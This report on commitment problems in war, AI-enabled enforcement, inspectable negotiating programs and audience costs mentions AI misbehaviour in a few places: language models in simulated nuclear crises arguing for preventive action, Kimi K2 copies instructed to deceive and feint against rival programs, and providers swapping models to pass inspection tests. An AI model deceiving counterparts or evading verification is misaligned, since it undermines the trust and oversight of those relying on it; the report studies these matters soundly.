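Both would prefer the binding split to war. A would take all of today's prize and 0.6 of tomorrow's, leaving B 0.4 tomorrow. But by then B could get 0.7 by fighting, or 0.9 if A gives in to its demands, so B would break the deal. A foresees this and attacks today. As Fearon points out, a declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later, and A attacks for that reason rather than because it expects an invasion. B is also worse off, because it gets only 0.3 instead of the 0.4 it would get if it could bind itself.

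Germany had a similar worry in 1914, when its leaders saw Russia's army growing. Russia might have liked to promise not to push so hard in the Balkans that it endangered Austria-Hungary, but Fearon thinks the promise would have been so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. Germany's fear made its leaders more willing to risk war, though Fearon doesn't claim that it caused the war by itself, since they seem to have hoped that Russia would back down.

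### Why a better negotiator does not solve this

Even if A hired a brilliant negotiator, human or AI, for tomorrow's talks, it could get at most 0.3, because B would fight rather than accept less than 0.7. Peace would then be worth 1.3 to A, which is still less than 1.5. Fearon suggests that a declining state could avoid the problem if it could commit itself to fight tomorrow rather than accept larger demands. With these numbers, that commitment would not be enough either, because it would also get A only 0.3.

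Bargaining skill would matter if the shift in power were smaller. If B's chance of winning tomorrow were between 0.4 and 0.6, A would prefer peace if it expected to bargain well tomorrow and war if it expected to bargain badly. Below 0.4, A would keep the peace however badly it bargained. Above 0.6, even the best negotiator could not get A enough to make peace worthwhile.

Better communication doesn't help either, because B has no hidden information that could reassure A, and an honest B would have to admit that it will want more tomorrow. B could give its AI negotiator a mandate never to ask for more than 0.4, but B could rewrite that mandate overnight.

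Learning more about an opponent can even make war more likely. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives the example of Britain in the 1930s. While British leaders were unsure how much Hitler wanted, they made concessions, hoping to satisfy him. After he occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia, they became increasingly confident that he wanted more than they were willing to concede. An AI system that had read Hitler's intentions correctly in 1936 might have ended the concessions sooner, but it would not have produced a deal.

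No authority enforces agreements between states, yet most agreements do not collapse at once. *Credibility and Commitment in Crisis Bargaining* (Fey, Meirowitz and Ramsay, 2013) offers one reason, using a model in which the state that makes an offer can withdraw it after the other side accepts. In the earlier example, A demands 0.85 and only a soft B agrees. B's agreement shows A that B is soft, so A could withdraw the offer and ask for more. But 0.85 was already the most that a soft B would concede, so A has no reason to. That deal remains the best A can get as long as power stays the same, but the lack of an enforcer becomes dangerous when power shifts.

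### How large a shift causes war

According to Powell's general condition, bargaining breaks down when the rise in what the growing state can secure by fighting is larger than the surplus that both sides save by not fighting. In the example, B can secure 0.3 by fighting today and 0.7 by fighting tomorrow, a rise of 0.4. War today would leave the two sides with 1.8 out of a possible 2, so the surplus is only 0.2 and bargaining breaks down. The same total shift need not cause war if it happens in small enough steps.

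Powell also works through a version that goes on indefinitely, in which war permanently destroys a fraction d of the prize. If the states care enough about the future, the declining state attacks when its rival's chance of winning is about to rise by more than d/(1 − d). That threshold is about 11 percentage points if war destroys a tenth of the prize, and 25 points if it destroys a fifth.

The condition covers two other situations that Fearon had treated separately. In one, attacking first brings a large advantage, so a state that keeps talking shifts power toward its opponent by giving it the chance to strike first. In the other, states bargain over things that are sources of power. In 1939 Finland refused to cede tiny islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defense of Leningrad. The Finns cared less about the islands than about what Stalin might demand once he had them.

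### Who controls the switch

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) mentions that advanced AI could help monitor arms control agreements and might allow countries to make binding commitments. In the example, B gets 0.4 by keeping the deal and could get 0.9 by breaking it, so a penalty would have to take away at least 0.5 to bind B. AI could contribute to such a penalty in several ways, but each depends on who controls the mechanism and whether a stronger B could take it over.

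**Faster detection.** A will notice without AI that B has broken the deal, because B will openly demand more. By then A can respond only with a war worth 0.1 to A. Detection is more useful if the deal limits B's growth and A learns of a violation while A is still strong. Suppose B agrees to limit its growth, so that its chance of winning a war tomorrow is 0.35 instead of 0.8. A can then count on at least 0.55 tomorrow, so it prefers peace. B gets up to 0.45, which is better than the 0.3 it would get if A attacked. Fearon notes that a rising state can have a reason to limit its own strength this way.

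B controls much of this mechanism, because it can expel inspectors or disconnect sensors. Either step would at least warn A, but the warning would help only if A still had time to act. Violations are also harder to see if B's growing power comes from AI. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage doubts that outside observation alone can show what a data center is computing. He suggests accounting for how a country uses its advanced chips, so that little computing power remains unexplained.

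The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran included a partly automatic penalty. Any participant could report a serious violation to the UN Security Council, and UN sanctions would return after a set time unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. A permanent member could not veto their return, because the sanctions returned if the Council did nothing. But governments still had to enforce them, and the procedure could not force a powerful state to do so.

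Brundage describes a more direct penalty, in which exporters of advanced chips could switch them off remotely if the buyer broke an agreement. Because the exporter controls the switch, this penalty restrains a country that depends on imported chips, but not the exporter or a rising state that makes its own chips.

**Goods held by a third party.** B could deposit something valuable, such as gold or computers, with a neutral country, which would return it only if B kept its word. Software could check the conditions and authorize the release, but the deposit would still be on some country's territory, where B might be able to seize it. If s is the chance that B could do so, the deposit has to be worth at least 0.5/(1 − s) to deter B from breaking its promise. That minimum is 0.5 if B has no chance of seizing the deposit, 1 if the chance is one half, and 5 if the chance is 0.9, which is more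 than twice the value of everything in dispute. The growth that tempts B to break its promise is also likely to increase s.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) proposes one way to reduce this danger. A country could keep many of its AI chips abroad and use them remotely, and the host could destroy them if the country broke its promise. To attack another country without losing the chips, the owner would have to capture them at the same moment, which is harder than attacking the victim alone. The arrangement also avoids the question of when to return the deposit, because the owner can keep using the chips.

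**Small steps.** Two sides that distrust each other can exchange concessions in many small pieces, so that neither loses much if the other stops. AI negotiators could make hundreds of such exchanges practical. Each side controls its own next step, and the stronger one can seize only what the other has already handed over. Fearon showed that this can keep the peace even when the concessions are sources of power, as long as each piece of land changes the military odds only slightly. Powell found that a jump in those odds could still cause war, for instance when the next piece includes a mountain pass, although the jump must be fairly large if fighting permanently destroys part of the prize. Small steps don't help in the two-period example, because B grows stronger whatever A hands over, and by tomorrow A has nothing left to trade for the 0.6 it is owed.

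### Promising not to use a decisive advantage

Patell and Guest apply the commitment problem to a future in which the United States develops very powerful AI well before its rivals. Some people think this lead could give the United States a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to get its way on everything indefinitely. Patell and Guest are unsure whether such an advantage is possible. But a rival that expected the United States to gain one might attack first, so Patell and Guest ask how the United States could promise not to use it to threaten other countries' survival.

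They sort the options into foreclosure guarantees, which make breaking the promise difficult or impossible, and costly signals, which they divide into four kinds.

| Costly signal | When the United States pays | Could it make the promise credible? |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | Now, whatever it does later | No |
| Installment costs | Later, whatever it does | No |
| Tying hands | Later, only if it breaks the promise | Only if the cost is at least as large as the gain from domination |
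| Reducible costs, such as a deposit | Now, but it recovers the money if it keeps the promise | Only if the cost is at least as large as the gain from domination |

Sunk costs fail to make a promise of restraint credible, for a reason that does not apply to ordinary threats. An aggressive United States would want to avoid a preventive war even more than a restrained one would, because it would be waiting for a chance to dominate, so it would accept any sunk cost that a restrained one would accept. A large enough penalty for breaking the promise avoids this problem. The rival still can't tell which kind of government it faces, but it no longer needs to, because even an aggressive one would do better to keep the promise.

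The penalty would have to be enormous, though. Voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country gained from it, and foreign governments could do little to a state that had outgrown them all. A deposit that looks huge today might be trivial for an economy transformed by AI. Patell and Guest speculate that prized historical artifacts might keep their value better, since AI would not make them more abundant.

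A restrained president might also lose an election or develop new ambitions once domination looks easy. In the paper's model, the rival refrains from attacking only if the chance of such a change is no greater than what the rival would lose in a preventive war divided by what it would lose by being dominated. If it would lose a fifth as much from war as from domination, it attacks once it puts that chance above 20 percent.

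Foreclosure guarantees would remove these worries if they worked. For example, the United States might build AI systems that cannot design decisive weapons or that refuse to help threaten another country. But developers can't yet make models refuse reliably, and a rival would have to verify the systems it knows about and confirm that there are no secret ones. An AI system that helped only with civilian research might still produce something with a military use, or help build a successor without the same limits. If weapons were designed to work only in self-defense, each side would favor rules for them that it secretly knew how to get around. A missile that switches itself off over a rival's territory needs a simpler rule, based only on its location.

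Patell and Guest consider deposits among the more promising costly signals, but politically remote. For the near future, they recommend combining several weaker measures, including regular diplomacy, respect for other countries' sovereignty in the written rules that guide AI models, stricter oversight of secret weapons programs and a larger role for Congress in decisions to attack. The wording of such measures would matter. One past bill on war powers defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involved members of the armed forces and that lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week. An AI-enabled first strike might fall outside that definition because it could involve no soldiers and be over in an hour.

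The United States would control every measure in this package, so none of them could stop a government determined to break its promise. They might still work if the rival is unsure whether the United States will gain a decisive advantage. Suppose the rival puts the chance that such an advantage is possible at 60 percent, the chance that the United States gets it first at 70 percent, and the chance that it would then use it to dominate at 60 percent. The product is about 25 percent, which is above the 20 percent threshold. If diplomacy and new laws lower the chance of domination to 40 percent, the product falls to about 17 percent and the rival waits. But a rival that was certain the United States would get the advantage first would wait only if it put the chance of domination below 20 percent, which is a lot to expect from measures that Washington could reverse.

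### When AI causes the shift

AI may also make power shift faster, which could outweigh anything it adds to enforcement. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns of a feedback loop in which a country with a small lead extends it by using its AI to build better AI and other technology. In Powell's terms, this would be a large shift in a short time. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so rivals may also disagree about who is ahead.

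In her volume with colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that a fast, transparent race could be safer than a long period in which nobody knows what rivals can do. Brundage thinks the speed itself is dangerous. They are partly describing different causes of war. A fast, transparent race might reduce private information, but it would make the commitment problem worse.

Between nuclear powers, the destructiveness of war discourages preventive attacks. In Powell's long-run version, once war destroys more than half of the prize, no change in the odds of winning can justify a preventive attack, because d/(1 − d) is then greater than 1. This assumes that war tomorrow would be as destructive as war today. That assumption fails in the most alarming predictions about AI, in which one side could destroy the other's nuclear weapons or shoot down every missile.

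Fearon, whose work started this line of research, doubts that AI will do so. In his chapter in the same volume, he argues that a defender could use decoys, isolate its command systems from outside networks, or smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's cities. The attacker could never test its plan under real conditions, and an enormous number of things would have to go right at once. He concludes that the danger is not great enough to justify an intensive arms race or preemptive attacks.

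His argument would reassure a government only if the government believed it. Karl Mueller, another contributor, points out that leaders act on what they think a technology can do, so a false belief that a rival is about to gain a decisive advantage could still lead to an attack. Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that it would, since officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and attacking a nuclear power's data centers would be extremely risky and might not stop its AI program. They think a preventive war would become more likely if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

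An AI adviser might give leaders little encouragement to wait when power is shifting. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), language models played rival states in simulated nuclear crises, and in every game about a change in power they generated arguments for acting before the balance shifted.

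## Negotiating programs that each side can inspect

Nobody can read a human envoy's mind to check her promise that her government will keep its word, but if the envoy were a computer program, the other side could ask to read its code. Open-source game theory studies players who show each other their programs before they play. Researchers in the field have found ways to make promises believable, but also a way that two well-designed programs could start a war neither government wanted.

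### Programs that cooperate with their copies

The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose A and B each decide whether to build a new missile, and each most wants to be the only one with it. In the table, A's payoff comes first.

| | B refrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A refrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A builds | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Whatever B does, A gets 1 more by building, and B faces the same choice. Both therefore build and get 2, although each would get 3 if both refrained. A promise to refrain doesn't help, because whoever makes it still does better by breaking it.

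In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz let each player submit a program that reads the other player's program and then acts. Suppose both submit this one: "If the other program is identical to this one, refrain. Otherwise, build." The programs match, so both refrain and each side gets 3. If B submits anything else, A's program builds and B gets at most 2. Neither side can gain by changing only its own program, so the pair is a program equilibrium. According to *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), the same copy-matching program had already appeared in papers from 1984 and 1988 and in a 1998 book.

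Two programs that always build are also in equilibrium, so inspection makes cooperation possible without guaranteeing it. The copy-matching program is also brittle. If one of B's engineers adds a comment, which the computer ignores, the two programs no longer match and A's program builds the missile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) uses this problem to motivate programs that respond to what the other program does rather than how it is written.

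Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) analyze one such program, DupocBot ("Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation"), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. DupocBot searches for a mathematical proof, up to some maximum length, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. If the proof system never proves anything false, no opponent can exploit DupocBot.

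The outcome is less obvious when two DupocBots meet, since each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. Earlier work by Andrew Critch and colleagues showed that they do cooperate if the search is long enough. The argument uses a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. Roughly, if a system can prove that a proof of some statement would make the statement true, it can prove the statement itself. Here, a proof that both programs cooperate would make both cooperate, so the proof exists and the programs find it.

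A program can also simulate its opponent and copy what the opponent does. But if both do this, A's program simulates B's, which simulates A's, and so on forever. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a fix, which is to give each program a small chance of cooperating without running a simulation. If that chance is 5 percent, the chain ends after 20 programs on average. The last one cooperates, so every program before it does too. If B instead submits a program that always builds, A's program still cooperates 5 percent of the time, which raises B's average payoff from 2 to 2.1, still well below 3. With three or more players, though, each simulation can start several others, and the computation may become unmanageable.

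### Two programs that cannot both get their way

Unlike the prisoner's dilemma, which has one outcome that both sides can recognize as cooperation, bargaining over territory has many, and the two sides disagree about which is best. In the earlier dispute, where war is worth 0.5 to A and 0.25 to B, two flexible programs would settle on a share of 0.625 for A. But A could submit a program that never accepts less than 0.7, and B could submit one that never concedes more than 0.55.

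| | B's program is flexible | B's program concedes at most 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| A's program is flexible | 0.625, 0.375 | 0.55, 0.45 |
| A's program insists on 0.7 | 0.70, 0.30 | 0.50, 0.25 (war) |

Either stubborn program would get its government a good deal from a flexible opponent, but together they cause a war. Each program does what its government wanted, yet both governments would have preferred any of the other three outcomes.

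Each side wants to commit first. If A writes its program to insist on 0.7 and B learns this before choosing its own, B does best to stay flexible and take 0.3. If neither can see what the other has done, each has to guess. By insisting on 0.7, A gains 0.075 if B is flexible and loses 0.05 if B has already committed, so A commits if it thinks the chance that B has committed is below 60 percent. The same numbers apply to B, so if both think the chance is fifty-fifty, both commit and they fight.

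Human negotiators can make the same mistake, but software might make it easier, because a government could lock in a program in seconds while its opponent took weeks to check it. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a London research group that studies worst-case outcomes from AI, has considered such a delay. Its *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, April 2026) describes two AI systems that can each bind a successor to demand 60 percent of a resource. Both may do so before either finds out about the other.

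A could try to avoid incompatible commitments with an escape clause, under which its program insists on 0.7 unless B has already made a conflicting commitment. But if B can read the clause, B knows that A will give way to a commitment and has a strong incentive to make one. A might therefore leave the clause out.

A could also refuse to learn what B has committed to. In DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), an agent can close the channel through which it would receive this information. If B knows that A won't receive its ultimatum, B gains nothing by sending one. This could give A time to prepare a better program, but it could also lead both sides to close their channels and then make incompatible demands.

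### Replacing the war without changing the bargaining

If negotiators can't rule out a clash of demands, they might still be able to make it less destructive. This is the idea behind safe Pareto improvements, a concept that *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) introduced. A safe Pareto improvement is a joint change to how agents bargain that leaves every side at least as well off as it would have been without the change, whatever the outcome would have been.

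In the example, A and B could agree beforehand that if their programs make incompatible demands, A will get 0.6 and B will get 0.4. Each side's share equals its chance of winning the war and, as before, A gets 0.1 more than it would from fighting and B gets 0.15 more. The other three cells of the table stay the same.

But the programs must keep bargaining as if a clash still meant war. If they don't, A will always insist on 0.7, because it now gets 0.6 from a clash and only 0.55 by giving way. B will always refuse to give way too, because it gets 0.4 from a clash and only 0.3 by giving way. Every negotiation will then end in a clash, and A will always get 0.6. If A had been nearly certain that B would be flexible, it could have expected almost 0.7 without the agreement, so the agreement would make it worse off.

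If the programs do behave as before, neither side can lose. Suppose each side commits with 60 percent probability, as in the equilibrium where both choose at random. They then clash 36 percent of the time. A gets 0.58 on average and B gets 0.33 if clashes lead to war. With the agreed split instead, those averages rise to 0.616 and 0.384. The governments don't need to know these probabilities to see that the agreement helps them.

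That is also why they might accept this agreement when they couldn't agree on a 0.6 to 0.4 split at the start. A may hope that its negotiator will get 0.7, while B hopes to concede only 0.55. The agreement only replaces war, so both can keep these hopes. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that governments delegate precisely because they can't predict what their negotiators will achieve. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Fellows' Spotlight*, which introduces a talk on the subject, adds that posturing may prevent the sides from revealing what they expect.

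It is hard to make a negotiator fear a harmless outcome as much as a war. Oesterheld and Conitzer illustrate how it might work with two imaginary countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want a desert with oil under it. Each parliament appoints a commission to decide whether to send the army. Each country's payoff is −3 if both send their armies and go to war, and 1 if both hold back.

The parliaments can instead tell their commissions not to raise armies. Each commission then decides only whether to send the country's leader to claim the desert, and must treat two competing claims as a loss of 3, like a war, even though two leaders arguing in the desert actually leave each country with 1. The new game looks the same to the commissions as the old one, so they should play it the same way and start an argument whenever they would have started a war.

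Each parliament gives this instruction only if the other does the same, since otherwise one country might send its leader while the other sends an army. The condition works like the copy-matching program. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest paying human commissioners according to the modified payoffs. A government using an AI negotiator might be able to build those payoffs into the system and let the other side check them.

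A related proposal would give an AI system an additional goal, called a surrogate goal. Suppose A builds a negotiator that gives slightly higher priority to protecting a certain empty barge than to protecting a port. If sinking the barge is no harder or riskier for B than attacking the port, B would rather threaten the barge. A's negotiator concedes as readily as before, but if B carries out the threat, A loses only the barge.

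### Why a state might refuse to join

An agreement can make both sides better off and still not be worth joining, because the offer to join may change how the other side behaves. DiGiovanni names three risks.

The first resembles a problem with insurance. If B knows that a clash will no longer mean war, it might demand more. The Center replies that A should join only if B makes the same demands whether or not A joins, a condition it calls participation independence. A could check this by reading B's program to see how it responds to opponents that stay out.

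Even this test may not be enough. Suppose B's program demands 60 percent from everybody, but B would have written one that demanded 50 percent if it had known no agreement was available. The program passes, yet the prospect of an agreement has raised B's demand. A can't find this out from the code, because it depends on what B's government would have written in a different situation. DiGiovanni says it is an open question whether a stricter condition that rules out such cases is necessary.

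B might also stay out and bargain harder against any state that joins, perhaps because it takes joining as a sign that the state fears war. The Center replies that A can offer the better fallback only to opponents that don't do this. Bargaining harder would then lose B the fallback, which would remove its reason to do so. But B might not look closely at A's conditions and might instead follow a rule of demanding more from any state that uses such agreements.

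This reply depends on assumptions about what each side believes. The Center's article, *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, first called them "mild", but the version updated in July 2026 calls them "arguably strong". That version also acknowledges an objection by Lukas Finnveden, who noticed that an opponent could exploit the published method because it offers the fallback unconditionally. The proposed repair is to make the offer conditional, but its author is not very confident that this works.

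Finally, the sides may disagree about the fallback itself. A might want a lottery that matches its estimate of the military odds, while B insists on a coin toss. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé let each program specify a set of acceptable fallbacks and choose one that appears in both sets. Under their assumptions, this guarantees each side at least as much as it would get by conceding everything.

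That guarantee is worth a lot if war is worse than surrender. In the Center's example, two countries dispute territory worth 100, and war would leave each with −50. The guarantee raises their worst result from −50 to 0. But in this report's running example, war gives A 0.5 and total surrender gives it nothing, so the guarantee doesn't prevent the war. It would help two nuclear powers facing annihilation more than it would help two states fighting over a province.

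DiGiovanni (2026) says in *CLR's 2027 SPI agenda plans* that a surrogate goal may have to come before any other bargaining commitment. If so, an AI system that hastily locks in a demand could prevent a better arrangement later. CLR wants to test whether current models recommend such hasty commitments.

### Showing a secret only to a program that cannot exploit it

The discussion so far assumes that A and B each know what war is worth to the other. When they don't, a state might want to prove its strength but fear that the proof would help its enemy. For instance, B could prove that it has well-hidden missiles by revealing where they are, but then A could destroy them.

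In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2023), DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton propose that a program reveal private information only if the receiving program is bound to use it in an agreed way. Before revealing anything, B's program would read A's program to check what it will demand after seeing the evidence and, in the missile example, whether it can pass the locations to A's generals.

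The earlier example, in which B could be tough or soft, shows what both sides could gain. When A thought the two types equally likely, it demanded 0.85 and got 0.675 on average. A soft B kept 0.15, while a tough B fought and got 0.35.

Now suppose A's program is bound to demand 0.64 from a B that proves it is tough and 0.84 from one that proves it is soft. A tough B gets 0.36, a soft B gets 0.16, and A gets 0.74 on average. A and both types of B gain, and there is no war. If A's program were not bound, a tough B would gain nothing by proving its type, because A would then demand 0.65, which is no better for B than war.

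Some governments would not want this technology. If A thought B was probably tough, it would make the safe demand of 0.65, and a soft B would keep 0.35. Once a tough B can prove its toughness, A can conclude that a silent B is soft and demand more, so a soft B would be better off if nobody could prove anything.

The harder problem is getting reliable evidence into the program. A program can reveal a file that lists 200 missiles, but the file doesn't show that the missiles exist. Inspectors or satellites might be able to check that, but they would have much more trouble assessing a government's resolve, since the government itself may not know how many casualties it would accept until a war has started.

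### What a neutral mediator cannot do

Perhaps the sides could tell their secrets to a neutral mediator instead, such as an AI system that neither of them controls. Economists have found limits on how well any mediator could do, no matter how intelligent it is.

In their classic paper *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983), Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite studied a buyer and a seller who each know privately what an object is worth to them. They showed that if either could value the object more, no voluntary procedure ensures that they trade whenever the buyer does, unless an outsider pays a subsidy. The buyer gains by understating the value and the seller by overstating it, and the payments needed to make both tell the truth exceed what the trade is worth. If both values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, even the best procedure misses every trade in which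 the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by less than 0.25.

Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay applied this method to war in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (2011). They looked for results that hold for any negotiating procedure that leaves states free to fight. If states are uncertain only about each other's costs of war, a procedure that always keeps the peace can exist. In the example with the tough and soft B, a mediator could propose 0.6, which A and both types of B prefer to war. But A has little reason to hire the mediator, because it expects 0.675 from making its own demand.

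Uncertainty about strength is worse. Suppose each state is equally likely to be strong or weak and knows only its own type. Evenly matched states each win half the time, and a strong state beats a weak one 80 percent of the time. War lowers each side's payoff by 0.05. A strong state therefore expects to win 65 percent of the time, so war is worth 0.6 to it.

To keep strong states from fighting, the mediator must give them at least 0.6 on average. A weak state can claim to be strong, so the mediator must give weak states just as much. The two sides together then need at least 1.2, but the prize is worth only 1. The mediator could discourage false claims by letting some of them lead to war, but then it would not always keep the peace. If each side instead lost 0.15 by going to war, a strong state would expect only 0.5 from fighting, and every state would accept an even split.

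A more capable AI mediator would face the same limit, because the result covers every procedure that relies on states' claims about themselves. Conditional disclosure can do better only because it replaces those claims with evidence that a weak state can't fake.

### Language models that read each other's programs

Most of this theory is about programs with a few lines of logic. An AI negotiator in 2026 is more likely to be a language model, whose behavior depends on weights, the billions of numbers learned in training. Even if a government published all the weights, its opponent couldn't work out from them what the model would accept in a crisis.

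One way around this is to have the model write a program that negotiates for it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models could understand and write such programs. They showed models 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time when the researchers hid the strategies' names, and 84 percent of the time when they replaced nearly every name in the code with a meaningless string. Models did worse on programs that make random choices. An error rate of about one in eight is high if the program belongs to a hostile army, though newer models would probably do better.

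The researchers then had copies of one model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. They told some copies to maximize their payoffs, some to do so without deceiving anyone, and others to deceive when it helped. After each set of ten rounds, each copy could read its opponent's last program and write a new one. The deceptive copies tried to exploit their opponents the most and used feints the most, but did not do much better than their opponents.

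The programs read their opponent's code most in the first set of rounds and then relied increasingly on how it had behaved. In the prisoner's dilemma, simple reciprocity worked well. States in a crisis may not have ten rounds in which to learn how an opponent behaves.

Cooperation also did not always win in a simulated population based on these results, in which more successful types became more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could take over and remain stable. In a second game, in which players collect colored coins on a grid, the plain payoff maximizers drove out both types.

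The other side can inspect a program that a model writes in advance, but that program can handle only the issues foreseen when it was written. If the program calls a language model during the talks, the other side can see where it does so but not what the model will output. Using the same model doesn't solve this either, because one government may have instructed it to insist on 0.7 and the other to concede no more than 0.55.

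Imperfect inspection may still help. Duclaux and colleagues also study programs that have only limited information about their opponent, such as its answers to test questions or the family of models it belongs to. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, greater transparency made more cooperation possible in equilibrium and led to more cooperation in a simulated evolutionary process. The experiments used abstract programs, not diplomats, and the prisoner's dilemma does not involve bargaining over terms.

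In a negotiation over territory, a readable program can also reveal the lowest share that A would accept. A would rather keep that minimum secret and prove only one useful fact, such as that its program will honor the fallback.

### Proving which model is running

Even a fully readable program is useless to B if A runs a different one. This already happens in commerce, usually for less sinister reasons. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin compared the outputs of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models with those of the original models, and found measurable differences in 11.

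Such tests need a reference copy and many sample answers, and a provider that expects a test can cheat. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), by Will Cai and colleagues, found that tests based only on text struggle to detect subtle substitutions, such as a compressed version of the model or a different model that answers only some requests. A government could use the approved model to answer the inspectors and another to negotiate.

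A zero-knowledge proof offers a stronger check. A could use one to show that a particular answer came from a model it had committed to earlier, without revealing the weights. Haochen Sun and colleagues reported in *zkLLM* (2024) that they could produce such a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes, a delay that would be acceptable in a peace negotiation. Leading models are much larger, though, and proof that A has kept using the same model doesn't show how that model will behave in the future.

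Secure hardware is faster. Some chips can sign a statement about which software they have loaded, and the other side can check the signature. But B then has to trust the chip's manufacturer, which may be based in A's country. A also has physical access to the chip, and in 2025 an attack called TEE.fail used such access to extract signing keys from Intel's secure hardware with equipment that cost less than 1,000 dollars.

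Suppose all of these checks work, so B has read A's program, understands it and knows that it is running. The program outputs "refrain", but A's leaders build the missile anyway. This can't happen in Tennenholtz's model, because the program's output is the player's action. That assumption is realistic for actions that software can carry out itself, such as releasing a deposit or sharing encrypted data, but not for the actions of an army. The agreement therefore still needs some penalty that A can't escape, as it would if humans had negotiated it.

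For states, it may therefore be more practical to inspect behavior than code. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies safe Pareto improvements that rely on promises whose violation others can observe, such as a promise not to use certain weapons. The sides could also promise to divide the territory according to the result of a game in which their negotiators only make announcements. B could see whether A's troops had crossed the border without understanding A's model, although by then it might be too late to respond effectively.

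## Public threats, audience costs and who pays when an AI made the threat

A government that won't let a rival inspect its programs can still commit itself to a threat by making it in public, if its voters would punish the leader for backing down. Fearon built a theory of crises on this punishment, known as an audience cost, in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994). An AI negotiator complicates the theory because voters may not blame a leader for words that a machine chose.

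### How a public threat binds a leader

Suppose backing down is worth 0 to a leader and fighting is worth −0.3. If an opponent challenges him, he backs down, and the opponent knows it. Now suppose he publicly threatens to fight, and voters will punish him if he doesn't. Call this punishment the audience cost, c. Backing down is then worth −c, so he fights only if c is more than 0.3. At c = 0.4 he prefers fighting to backing down, and an opponent who knows these numbers believes him. At c = 0.2 he would still back down, and the threat only reduces his payoff from 0 to −0.2.

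The threat is a gamble for him too. If the opponent's concession is worth 0.5 to him, he gains 0.5 when the threat works and loses 0.3 when it fails. He should make the threat only if he thinks the opponent is at least 37.5 percent likely to concede.

A public threat can also reveal resolve that a leader already had. A leader who values fighting at −0.6 would back down even with an audience cost of 0.4, so he would lose 0.4 whenever an opponent called his bluff. He has more reason to keep quiet than a leader who is willing to fight, so an opponent who hears a threat should think it more likely that the leader means it.

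In Fearon's model, both leaders choose at each moment whether to attack, back down or escalate, and audience costs grow as the public confrontation goes on. If one side visibly reaches the point where it would rather fight than back down, the other can back down. But if both reach that point before either learns which is more resolute, they fight, possibly over something neither would have gone to war for at the start. In a 2005 model, Bahar Leventoğlu and Ahmer Tarar found that public demands can create a prisoner's dilemma in which both sides demand too much.

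### Whether voters punish empty threats

Audience costs are hard to observe because leaders who expect heavy punishment for backing down will avoid making the threat. Researchers have therefore turned to surveys about hypothetical crises. *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz 2007) provided the first direct evidence this way, by comparing public approval of a leader who threatened and backed down with approval of one who stayed out. The leader who backed down lost support across a wide range of conditions, and lost more at higher levels of escalation. People who disapproved tended to mention the leader's inconsistency, damaged credibility or incompetence.

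This comparison doesn't show whether a threat is believable, because the leader in the example is choosing between backing down and fighting. An opponent needs to know how voters would judge him after a war. Trager and Vavreck, in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* (2011), measured approval of an American president after each possible ending: staying out, winning a concession, backing down, winning a war and losing one. They found that in some circumstances backing down would lower a president's approval more than fighting a war he could not win. In those circumstances, a president who cared only about approval would carry out his threat even if he expected to lose.

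Trager and Vavreck also found that a president can raise his audience costs by making a specific threat, since breaking one hurt him more than breaking a vague one. They compare George H. W. Bush's statement that Iraq's aggression against Kuwait "will not stand" with John F. Kennedy's announcement that the navy would turn back any ship carrying offensive weapons to Cuba, which left Kennedy much less room to retreat. Americans disliked a broken threat whichever party the president belonged to, but after a lost war they approved of Democratic presidents more than Republican ones.

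Voters might dislike an empty threat because the leader broke his word, or because they think he shouldn't have made the threat at all. Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger separated these reasons in 2016 by adding a scenario in which the leader makes a threat and carries it out. *The Generalizability of IR Experiments* repeated their experiment in seven democracies in early 2023, with about 14,000 people in the main comparison. The table shows the effects on a seven-point approval scale.

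| | Following through, compared with staying out | Backing down, compared with following through | Backing down, compared with staying out |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, original study | −0.56 | −0.80 | −1.36 |
| United States, 2023 | +0.38 | −1.02 | −0.64 |
| Brazil | −0.07 | −0.79 | −0.87 |
| Germany | −0.50 | −0.42 | −0.91 |
| India | +0.53 | −0.82 | −0.29 |
| Israel | −0.55 | −0.20 | −0.75 |
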